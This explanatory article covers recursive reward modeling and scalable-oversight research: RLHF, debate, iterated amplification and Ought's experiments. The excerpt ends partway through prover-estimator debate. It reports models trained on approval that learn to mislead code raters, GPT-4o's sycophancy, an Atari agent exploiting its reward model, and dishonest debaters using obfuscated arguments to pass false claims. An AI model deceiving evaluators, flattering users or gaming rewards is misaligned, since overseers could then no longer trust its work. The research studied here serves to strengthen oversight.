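# Recursive reward modeling and what became of task decomposition for evaluation

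## The problem of judging work that people cannot check

Recursive reward modeling is a proposal for training AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, proposed it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). People would first train helper models on tasks they can judge. With those models' help, they would then judge a more capable model's work on a harder task and use their judgments to train it. Researchers have since built several parts of this scheme, including models that write critiques for human judges, but they have seldom attempted the whole. The proposal extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that developers still use, and is meant to address a weakness of that method.

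### Training on comparisons

Reinforcement learning works by trial and reward. A system acts, a number comes back, and training makes the actions that earned high numbers more likely. In a video game the score supplies the number. For most work nobody can write down a formula for it: how would one score a backflip from the joint angles of a simulated robot? Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human comparisons. Their procedure runs three processes side by side:

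1. The policy, meaning the model in training, acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. People watch two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, adjusts its scores to fit the comparisons collected so far. These scores are the predicted reward in the first process.

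The hired raters took three to five seconds per comparison, and about an hour of such feedback was enough to teach the backflip. People looked at less than 1% of what the policy did, and the reward model scored the rest. The raters only had to recognize a good backflip, not perform or program one. With language models, raters compare two answers to the same request instead of two clips.

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that links scores to choices. Write $r(A)$ for the score of output A. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

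$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that raters will pick A 73% of the time. If a rater picks A, the training penalty is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If the rater picks B, the penalty is $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31, and training shifts the scores toward B more strongly than it would have shifted them toward A. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win, so a rating has meaning only in comparison with others.

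### When the rater misses the flaw

The formula relates scores to people's choices, which can be mistaken, and has no term for whether A is actually better than B. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This is a reasonable model of lapses in attention, which cause errors in both directions that cancel out over many comparisons. It does not help when most raters overlook the same flaw.

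*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it lies inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's absolute path started with the name of that directory. A rater who tested the program might see that it opens a file in "/safedir" but not one in "/etc", and pass it. But the check also accepts files in "/safedir_private", because their paths start with the same characters, and symbolic links (files that point to other files) inside "/safedir", which can lead anywhere on the disk.

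Suppose raters also see a secure program, which follows links and compares the paths directory by directory but is longer and harder to read. If seven raters in ten prefer the shorter, insecure program, the best-fitting scores put it ahead by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. A thousand more raters of the same kind would only make this estimate more precise. The policy then trains against these scores. Flaws that raters notice become rarer because they lower the reward, but flaws that raters miss are not penalized. Anything that makes a program look finished raises the reward, whether or not the program works. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, describe the likely result as answers that look good to the evaluator and are systematically flawed.

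The size of this effect in practice is harder to measure than the argument suggests. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the programming half of their study, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. After the model was trained, the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The programs had also become less readable, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the students relied on their own simple tests. There were too few human ratings of code to fit a reward model, so the model was instead rewarded when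 its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, which are roughly what a hurried person would try.

These figures may be unreliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that, in their view, made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs for one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, which follows from how the reward is built. It remains uncertain how often ordinary training produces models that mislead people as a result.

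A related failure has reached a public product. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model answered with praise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, treats this as a case of the misalignment that current RLHF techniques can promote. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which bias in the preference data biases the reward, which in turn changes the model's behaviour. Sycophancy can arise even when raters miss nothing, if they like agreement a little more than they should.

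### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving reliable training feedback on work that is hard for people to evaluate. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which used it in a narrower sense. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The designers care about how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training run, so the designers rely on signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on that signal. Amodei and colleagues proposed showing the robot its true reward, based on such an inspection, for only a small share of its attempts. The robot would learn which of the quick signals predict that reward and under which conditions they stop predicting it.

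In the robot's case, somebody can always find out the truth, but doing so is expensive. Later authors use the term for a different difficulty. Saunders and colleagues ask how to give feedback on tasks that are difficult for humans to evaluate, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) refers to supervising models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost of frequent evaluation and the complexity of the work under the same heading.

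The two difficulties call for different remedies. If inspection is merely expensive, one can pay for more of it or choose carefully what to inspect, but if the inspector lacks the knowledge, more time may not help. Both difficulties can apply to the same work, as with the file-opening program. A security engineer might see the problem within a minute, and hiring one is a matter of cost. A rater who has never heard of symbolic links could spend the afternoon on the program and still pass it. When no available expert can assess the work, only the second difficulty remains, and proposals to help the judge are meant to address it.

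### Two sibling proposals

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a question too big to answer alone, such as what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document, into smaller questions. Copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers into a reply. The model then trains to predict that reply from the original question, and the improved model supplies the copies for the next round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes this as training a model M to imitate a human who has access to M. At first the copies answer at random and the person does all the work. Once the model can reproduce the person's simple answers, the person and the copies together can answer slightly harder questions, and the model trains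 on those answers in turn. The experiments covered five toy problems. In one, the model had to apply a permutation of 64 items up to 64 times, a task that can be split into applying it 32 times and then 32 times more. The model learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

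*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) takes a different approach. Two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Each model is trained to win. Asked where to go on vacation, one model says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed all these considerations but can follow the one line of argument that the debaters pick out. The method depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. A counting problem shows why that might be true. If one debater lies about how many primes there are below a million, its count for at least one half of the range must also be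 wrong, and the opponent points to that half. After about twenty such halvings, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. In the idealized version, with perfect debaters, a judge with modest computing power can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger than the class of problems whose solutions such a judge could check directly. The only experiment was much simpler. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents argued over which pixels to reveal.

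Later work on debate found problems and solved some of them. The 2018 theory assumed that an honest debater could carry out an exponentially long computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols that need only a computation of polynomial length. Experiments with human debaters revealed a problem that is harder to fix, in which the dishonest side builds an argument so long and tangled that the honest side has no short rebuttal. Tests of whether debate helps a judge have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports a benefit, but notes that earlier one- and two-turn debates on the same reading-comprehension questions gave no significant improvement. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were more accurate when the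 models had been trained to debate.

### Splitting a task to do it and splitting it to judge it

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling are both called "task decomposition." Iterated amplification divides the task itself, while recursive reward modeling divides the evaluation of the result. To write the file-opening function in parts, one contributor might work out the file's true location, another might write the test for whether that location is allowed, and someone would join the pieces into a program. To judge a finished program in parts, evaluators would ask separate questions, such as whether it lets through a directory with a similar name and whether it lets through a link, and combine the answers into a verdict.

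An omission is harder to notice when judging a function than when writing it. A function with a missing piece will probably fail to run, but a verdict looks just as complete when the evaluator has left out a question. Leike and colleagues therefore want the breakdown of an evaluation to be exhaustive, because a model's behavior may change in any direction during training on an aspect that nobody assesses.

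Training also uses the results in different ways. In iterated amplification as Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested it, the model learns to copy the team's answer, so fooling the team brings no reward, but the model's target is never better than what the team could assemble. When the task is split up to produce a score instead, the model can look for solutions the team could not have built, but it can just as easily find flaws in the team's checking.

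Decomposing a task to do it overlaps with decomposing it to judge it, since judging a program is itself a task that can be given to a person working with a set of model copies. Christiano and colleagues suggested using the output of such a team to define a reward, and Leike and colleagues describe their own method as an instance of iterated amplification with reward modeling in place of imitation. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists task decomposition as a kind of scalable oversight and describes it as dividing a complex task into easier subtasks, which fits doing the work at least as well as judging it. Real projects often do both at once. If a model summarizes a long book chapter by chapter, the final summary is built from the chapter summaries, and a rater who has not read the book can also check it against them. An experiment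 that introduces both uses together cannot show which one produced an improvement.

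## The 2018 proposal, step by step

Leike and colleagues base their scheme on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn what a user wants accurately enough from data, much as an image classifier learns to tell cats from dogs without anyone writing down the difference. Their Assumption 2 is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behavior that leads to it. Ordinary RLHF already depends on Assumption 2, as in the backflip example. The recursive version depends on it at every level, because helping to evaluate a piece of work has to be easier than doing the work.

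"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" leaves the word "easier" fairly open. The word can mean less labor or fewer insights, and the paper also suggests a reading from computational complexity theory. The one exception it names is tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. An engineer who asks whether a bridge design is safe and gets only a "yes" has to redo the analysis to check it. The paper proposes asking for an explanation too, since checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

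The repair works better for some answers than for others. If a road map allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once, the model can supply the route and anyone can trace it. If there is no such trip, nobody knows a general way to produce a proof short enough to check quickly, and most complexity theorists believe there is none. A similar difficulty arises when evaluators want assurance that a program has no security holes, as they often do. One malicious file name is enough to prove that a hole exists, but a proof that there are none has to cover every possible input.

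### Training the helper, then the next model

Some work is too technical for most people to judge, such as raw machine code. Other work is too complex, such as a corporate network, or has effects that show up late, such as a new gene released into an ecosystem. For such tasks Leike and colleagues propose the following procedure. (An agent here is a model that acts, whether by moving a robot or by writing text.)

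1. People train a first agent, $A_1$, by ordinary reward modeling, as in RLHF, and judge its outputs unaided.
2. $A_1$ then helps people judge the outputs of a second agent, $A_2$. A new reward model learns from these assisted judgments, and $A_2$ trains against it.
3. The procedure repeats. At step $k$, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps people evaluate outcomes while $A_k$ is in training.

The helper $A_{k-1}$ might, for example, look up background information, summarize a large amount of data, interpret what happens inside $A_k$, or solve a subproblem that the person has separated out. In each case, $A_{k-1}$ learns to help evaluate $A_k$'s task, which is a different task from the one $A_k$ is learning. The helper's task also has to be simpler and narrower, or the helper would be as hard to train as $A_k$.

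Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, give a compact way to see what the recursion changes. They write the feedback collected at time $i$ as

$$D_i = G(S_1, A_1, \dots, S_i, A_i;\ \Theta^H),$$

where the $S$ and $A$ terms are the situations and actions so far (here $A_i$ is an action, not an agent), $\Theta^H$ stands for the person's preferences, and $G$ is whatever process turns all this into feedback. The reward model learns from the $D$ terms. In recursive reward modeling, the earlier agents become part of $G$, and everything else stays the same, so a helper's mistake enters the data as if it were the person's own view.

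The scheme is easiest to describe as training the agents one after another, but Leike and colleagues suspect that training them together would work better in practice, because each helper would then train on the right kind of output. The agents could share parameters or even be copies of one model in different roles. Experience with ordinary reward modeling also favors training them together. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike described an agent that played the Atari game Hero, in which shooting spiders earns points. The agent stood close to a spider, began to shoot and then turned away. The reward model gave a reward as if the shot were about to hit, so the agent kept doing this. People who keep giving feedback during training can correct such a loophole, but a reward model that has stopped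 learning stays exploitable, and presumably a helper would too.

As $k$ grows, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation, and each judgment becomes coarser and covers more. Leike and colleagues expect users to leave details to the automated systems once they trust them. They suggest establishing that trust separately, through methods such as testing, interpretability and formal verification.

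### A fantasy novel, judged at two levels

The paper's main example is an agent that learns to write fantasy novels. At 240 words a minute, a 100,000-word manuscript takes about seven hours to read, and each comparison requires reading two manuscripts. Five thousand comparisons would take one full-time reader about 35 years.

At the lower level, people train helpers for separate parts of the evaluation. One summarizes the plot, another summarizes how the characters develop, and others check spelling and grammar or assess the flow of the prose. People judge the helpers' work themselves, for instance by choosing the better of two summaries of the same story. These judgments are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the helper. Leike and colleagues argue that each of these jobs is strictly simpler than writing a novel, because it concerns one aspect of the book and requires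 far less text, and that most educated people could do it.

At the upper level, the novelist agent produces two manuscripts. The person reads the summaries and the helpers' notes, perhaps reads a chapter or two, and picks the better book. A second reward model learns to predict which manuscripts people prefer when they have this help, and the novelist learns to maximize that model's scores. A person makes the judgment at both levels, and the helpers only provide information for judging the novel.

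This account leaves out how people would evaluate the summarizer. Most educated people could summarize a novel, but to judge whether someone else's summary is faithful, they would still have to spend seven hours reading the book. Developers could train the summarizer on short stories and hope that the skill carries over to novels. They could also add a level by training a model to summarize single chapters, since people can check those summaries against the text. That model would help people judge summaries of whole books, and the model trained on those judgments would help them judge novels.

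Leike and colleagues' second example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. In his slides *Scalable agent alignment*, Leike (2019) split the evaluation of such a paper into four helper tasks: whether it is well written, whether it is novel, whether the experiments are correct and whether the proofs are correct. In his illustration the answers are yes, yes, yes and "not applicable", and the person approves the paper. Leike and colleagues argue that this evaluation is feasible because peer reviewers routinely assess work they could not easily have produced.

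The 2018 proposal also compares the scheme to a company in which each manager, up to the chief executive, evaluates only the people directly below, with help from other teams. The user teaches employees their jobs, teaches managers how to evaluate, and instructs the chief executive. Such a company could solve problems that no single person could even assess quickly. The comparison assumes that every employee is very competent. It also brings to mind a familiar weakness of large companies, where bad news tends to get lost on its way up.

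### The analogy with "there exists" and "for all"

To show how far the method might reach, Leike and colleagues borrow an analogy with formal logic from the 2018 paper on debate. Suppose a person's verdict is simply pass or fail, and write $\varphi(x)$ for "output $x$ passes". In plain reward modeling the agent searches for an output that passes, which is like solving the formula

$$\exists x\ \varphi(x),$$

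read "there exists an $x$ such that $\varphi(x)$ holds".

Finding such an $x$ can be much harder than checking it. Their example is the round trip through every town. Twenty towns allow about 60 quadrillion different round trips, but checking a given one takes twenty look-ups. Problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly form the class NP, and those it can also solve quickly form the class P. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, and Leike and colleagues cite this belief as support for their assumption that evaluation is easier than production.

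With a helper, the formula becomes

$$\exists x\ \forall y\ \varphi(x, y),$$

In the formula "there exists an $x$ such that for all $y$, $\varphi(x,y)$ holds", helping corresponds to "for all". A reader asked why in the comments on Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), the LessWrong post that announced the paper, and Leike's answer there is clearer than the paper. One agent proposes a plan $x$, and the helper replies with the largest weakness $y$ it can find. The person decides whether $y$ really is a weakness and how serious it is, then passes or fails the plan. The first agent wins if the plan passes, and the helper wins if it fails. To be sure of winning, the first agent needs a plan that survives every objection.

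In the example of the program that should open files only inside "/safedir", $x$ is the program, $y$ is a file path that the helper expects to get past the check, and the person runs the program on that path to see what happens. Each further level of recursion adds another quantifier, alternating between "there exists" and "for all". Almost every statement that mathematicians care about needs only a finite number of alternations, so the authors suggest that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

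Christiano, commenting on the same post, restated the idea in terms of optimization. Finding the action that earns the most reward is NP-complete for reward functions in general, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP. If the reward computation can use an oracle, an imaginary device that solves any NP problem in one step, then finding the best action moves up to the next, harder level of the polynomial hierarchy. He called the analogy loose because training does not actually find the best action at each step.

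That looseness matters most for the quantifier "for all". The formula is true only if no objection would succeed, but the person sees only the objection that the helper found. If the helper doesn't find "/safedir_private", the insecure program passes even though the formula is false.

Human error is a further problem for the analogy. In logic, $\varphi(x,y)$ is either true or false, and Leike and colleagues assume that the user can work out which in a reasonable time. But a real person sometimes accepts a bad objection or rejects a sound one. The formula then describes what the person approves, and adding levels does not fix this if people make the same mistakes at every level. When discussing debate, Leike and colleagues ask whether humans can judge accurately if the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. The same question applies to a helper that is rewarded when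 a person accepts its objection. The belief that P and NP differ also concerns how fast the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows with the size of the problem, so it does not show whether people find research papers easier to judge than to write.

### Missing questions and accumulating errors

Leike and colleagues raise two difficulties. One is that the breakdown of an evaluation has to be exhaustive. The helpers listed for the fantasy novel, for example, do not check originality, so a novelist agent that combined passages from published books could do well on plot, character, grammar and flow. They hope to apply the method to this problem too. One agent would propose how to break the evaluation down, and another would point out aspects the proposal omits. People might not think of originality unprompted but would recognize the omission once it was pointed out. Later real-world outcomes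 could also provide feedback on the breakdown, but harm may already have occurred by then.

In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leike said that agents that propose such breakdowns were in the "very far future". For now, he pictured human experts specifying the breakdown by hand, which he thought would probably be enough for many tasks at a recursion depth of three or five. Past some depth, a task would be so far beyond people that they would not know how to break down its evaluation.

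The other difficulty is error accumulation, in which a helper's small mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the agent that people train with its help. A calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose a helper at the bottom of a hierarchy notices a flaw, and the warning has to pass through three levels before it affects the final verdict. If each level picks up the warning and passes it on 90% of the time, it gets through with probability

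$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73.$$

More than a quarter of such warnings are lost. Now put two independent checks at each level, either of which is enough to pass the warning on. A level fails only if both checks fail, which happens $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of the time, and the warning gets through with probability

$$0.99^3 \approx 0.97.$$

Most of the improvement depends on the checks being independent. Two copies of one model, trained on the same raters' judgments, tend to miss the same things. If the second check also misses half of the warnings that the first one misses, each level fails 5% of the time and the result is $0.95^3$, or about 86%. If it misses all of them, the result stays at 73%. Extra checks also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 10% of sound programs, two independent checks together flag 19% of them, and the reward model learns to penalize good work.

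The result also depends on whether each level relies on the one below. If all three levels inspected the program themselves and each independently caught 90% of flaws, only one flaw in a thousand would escape them all. A hierarchy can therefore reduce errors as well as compound them. Leike and colleagues leave open which would happen. They suggest that ensembles, groups of models whose answers are pooled, and agents trained to look for mistakes and counteract them might both help.

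If the errors stay within bounds, they think one could argue by mathematical induction that the whole hierarchy is aligned. The first agent is trustworthy, and a trustworthy agent always helps to produce a trustworthy successor, so every agent in the sequence is trustworthy. The argument works only if the second premise holds every time. If it holds 90% of the time, the result after three levels is the 73% above. Even that figure may be optimistic, because it is calculated as if flaws arose at random, whereas training favors the ones that go unreported.

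### What the proposal added, and what its critics asked

In the comments on Vika's post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, asked whether the agenda was new. He pointed out that Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively. Wei Dai was glad that more people would work on Christiano's approach, but disappointed that DeepMind probably had no independent one. An independent approach would be useful because proposals that share a structure are likely to fail for the same reasons.

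Leike replied, "I'm not entirely sure." His team had taken amplification to mean training a model to imitate an expert's reasoning step by step. Recursive reward modeling requires people only to judge outcomes, though they may also comment on the reasoning behind them. Leike and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Imitating expert reasoning is meant to produce systems that people can more easily interpret and trust, but it may not be economically competitive, depending on how good the expert's reasoning is.

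Christiano replied that he meant iterated amplification as a very general framework that included recursive reward modeling, though he understood that the DeepMind team had arrived at the idea mostly independently. The answer to Wei Dai is therefore that the 2018 paper contributed a more specific version of an existing loop, in which people judge outcomes and the next agent learns by reinforcement. The paper also described what could go wrong.

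Wei Dai also questioned the assumption that the user is a safe judge. People's judgment is known to be sound only in a narrow range of situations, and a very capable AI could change the user's surroundings beyond that range. Leike agreed that this was important but said it was outside the paper's scope, which was how to align one agent with one user. Wei Dai did not accept that the two problems could be separated. He imagined a user that is itself an AI, with sensible preferences over familiar cases and partly random ones elsewhere. An agent that faithfully pursued the random preferences would count as aligned under a naive definition, though few people would want to call it that. Recursive reward modeling is exposed to this objection because people at its upper levels have to judge work far from anything they know, using a helper's account of it.

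A year later, in the 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leike said that recursive reward modeling was still "only in the idea stage". He illustrated it with an agent that designs computer chips. An expert who could not follow the full design could still list what matters about a chip, such as its speed and heat output. For each item, people would train a helper to produce a report or a benchmark result. If the heat report was too hard to judge, they would break down its evaluation too, and so on until they reached tasks they could judge directly. Training would then start with the simplest tasks and work upward. At the end, a single model would learn to predict the verdict of the whole tree of people and helpers, so that nobody had to run the tree on every draft.

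Leike wanted to know whether reward modeling without recursion works well enough to build on, and how errors accumulate. He said his team had not yet done much work on errors. Part of the difficulty was finding a task to test. The task had to be too hard for people to evaluate unaided, or recursion would be unnecessary, but easy enough for the AI systems of 2019 to learn. He called these requirements very contradictory.

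One way around this was to handicap the judge artificially. Researchers could pretend that no program can tell who has won a game of chess, and rely on an amateur to say whether a position is checkmate. A helper could make the amateur's job much easier by coloring the squares under threat. Leike thought such an experiment might show how to cope with a training signal that is sometimes wrong, but he thought there were easier ways to study this. The experiment also wouldn't impress anyone, since machines could already play chess. He expected a better opportunity once researchers had used ordinary reward modeling on so many tasks that they were running out of ones people could judge directly, or when a suitable task turned up.

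Leike was most doubtful about tasks that are difficult to ground, meaning they have no bottom level where people can simply see what is right. His example was a book on moral philosophy. A person can say whether the book is novel and interesting and whether it makes intuitive sense. But real progress in moral philosophy should change the reader's values for the better, and Leike did not know a good way to evaluate that. He also mentioned that an agent may fail to optimize even a correct reward function. The paper presents the proposal as a set of research questions and warns against treating it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

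### Four conditions for full recursion

Leike and colleagues give no test for whether a project has carried out their proposal, so the following checklist is an interpretation of their description. Meeting all four conditions can be called full recursion.

1. **People train the helper with their own feedback.** In the novel example, the helpers learn by reward modeling too. A helper that somebody programs by hand does not meet this condition.
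2. **The help informs a human judgment.** A person sees the helper's output and gives the verdict. If a model gives the verdict alone, this condition fails.
3. **The assisted judgments train the next model.** An experiment that measures only whether people judge more accurately with help stops short of this.
4. **There is a further round on a harder task.** The model that people trained with assisted judgments must go on to help them judge something harder, and those judgments must again train a model.

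The proposal allows one model to play several roles, so the conditions do not require separate models. How much harder the next task must be is open to interpretation. Leike's chess experiment would meet the first three conditions but not the fourth, because the chess player does not then help people judge anything else. The two-level version of the fantasy novel example also fails the fourth condition. It would meet all four with the extra level, in which a chapter summarizer helps people train a book summarizer, which then helps them train the novelist.

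## People judging in small pieces: experiments of 2018 to 2020

The language models of 2018 were too weak to help anyone judge difficult work, so researchers used people to test whether a judgment can be split up. The research organization Ought studied this under the name factored cognition. It wanted to know whether a group can solve a hard problem if each member sees only a small part of it and passes on an answer. Ought's first experiments split up the task itself. Later ones split up the evaluation of an expert's work, which is closer to recursive reward modeling. The experiments involved no machine learning, and more than 60 participants together put in over 150 hours a week.

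### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) worked with reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. Either way, the expert then supported the claim with a small tree of subclaims, each backed by quotations from the review. A different expert added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations.

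Judges saw only parts of the tree and never the review. One judge might see the main claim with its subclaims and say how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Another would see a single subclaim with its quotations and say how likely it was, given those quotations. A judge typically read a few hundred characters, while a review might run to 5,000. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

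Four people rarely agree, so Ought combined their answers by comparing a chosen percentile of the judgments with a threshold. If four judges put a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step fails at any threshold above that. Of the 51 reviews, 49 had enough judgments on every step, 2,722 in all.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
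|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| A tree with subclaims, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of about 50%, so 69% is a modest gain. It is also a best case, because Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, separately for each row, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping false ones rare. For the trees with subclaims, the best setting was roughly to follow the most skeptical judge. With the median judgment and a threshold of 75%, accuracy on the same trees was 55%.

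The difference between the last two rows matters most for recursion, because it is the only sign that a further level of splitting helps. Ought does not claim that the difference is real, and some judges in the bottom row also saw more text than those in the row above. The experts who had read the whole review supplied the correct answers, but Ought did not have ordinary participants judge the claims after reading it, so the experiment cannot show how much accuracy people lose by judging in pieces.

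Ought examined the errors at an intermediate setting, where nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed. In eight of the nine, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert writing rebuttals could see this but had no way to tell the judges, because no quotation from the review could show that evidence was missing. Leike and colleagues had asked for exhaustive breakdowns to avoid such omissions.

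In other cases, the relevant context was spread across too much of the review to quote. A claim that a film featured high-school activists was supported with quotations about "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Readers of the whole review could tell from details such as one character's college degree that Ebert meant immature people in their twenties. True claims failed for a similar reason. One review conveys admiration for a film through its description of a decent woman's string of small humiliations, but no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality.

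Ought proposed letting rebuttals include explanations and using larger trees with simpler steps, but had not tried either. When every step must pass, adding steps can lead judges to reject more sound arguments. If judges approve a sound step 90% of the time, a sound argument of four steps passes about 66% of the time and one of ten steps about 35%.

Ought concluded that people who each judge a small piece of an argument can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method was brittle even for arguments of a few steps. Even that result may not hold for other claims, because Ought's staff wrote the claims tested and chose ones that suited a two-level tree.

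### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Ought's experts could use only a few short quotations to make a false claim look good. Experiments at OpenAI showed that a dishonest arguer with more room can do more to mislead. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues built on the 2018 debate proposal, looking for ways to let non-expert evaluators get correct answers from experts. *Debate update* (2020), by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

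The dishonest side found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Debaters who dodged questions had to state explicit claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. Others made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers responded by introducing cross-examination, in which a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement had to explain what it meant. They found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a conclusion that both debaters know is false but that contain a few wrong steps neither can locate.

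Suppose the dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime. If it were not, it would have a divisor between 2 and 89, because 90 × 90 is more than 8,051. The debater therefore lays out 88 steps: 2 does not divide 8,051, 3 does not divide it, and so on up to 89. Every step is right except the one about 83, since 83 × 97 = 8,051. A judge who checks ten steps at random has an 11% chance of finding the error.

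The honest debater can know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. If an odd number $p$ is prime, dividing $2^{p-1}$ by $p$ always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing $2^{8050}$ by 8,051 leaves 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime, but the test does not indicate what its divisors are. 8,051 is small enough that the honest debater could try all 88 possible divisors. Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors no known method can find in a reasonable time. For that number, the honest debater can only insist that some step is wrong. Halving the range, as in the prime-counting debate, does not help, because the honest debater cannot tell which half contains a divisor.

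A judge who checks one step at random will almost always miss the error, because nearly every step is right, just as in an honest argument. If judges rate each of the 88 steps separately, without knowing where the divisor is, the correct rating for each is 87/88, or about 99%. Every step then passes under Ought's rule, and so does the false conclusion. Checking all the steps would work, but then the debaters could just write out the whole proof.

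The judge could instead distrust any long argument that a single error would ruin, but honest arguments often have the same form. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics as trees. The trees already had 20 to 30 nodes with much of the argument still missing. To side with the honest debater on a final step, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable to demand.

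They concede that a judge might see through the divisor example, because a search through all possible factors looks nothing like a proof that a number is composite. Their general method is harder to recognize. To defend a false claim $F$, the debater picks a statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both $A$ and "$A$ implies $F$". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If $A$ is true, the implication is false, and if $A$ is false, the implication is true, because logicians count any implication from a false statement as true. The debater then splits each assertion in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, of which one is false, and nobody knows which.

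As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they studied. But nobody had systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so the experiments do not show how often the tactic would succeed. Barnes and Christiano considered it a possible limitation of both debate and iterated amplification. Recursive reward modeling seems vulnerable to the same tactic, because a helper can warn a person only about flaws it can find.

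### Prover-estimator debate

Barnes and Christiano thought that people could still trust arguments that were either small enough to search or so robust that they would be wrong only if they contained many flaws. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) builds on the idea of robustness, and its protocol no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw.

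1. One model, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. The other model, the estimator, states how probable each subclaim is.
3. The prover picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The two repeat this on the chosen subclaim until the last round, when a person judges a claim directly.

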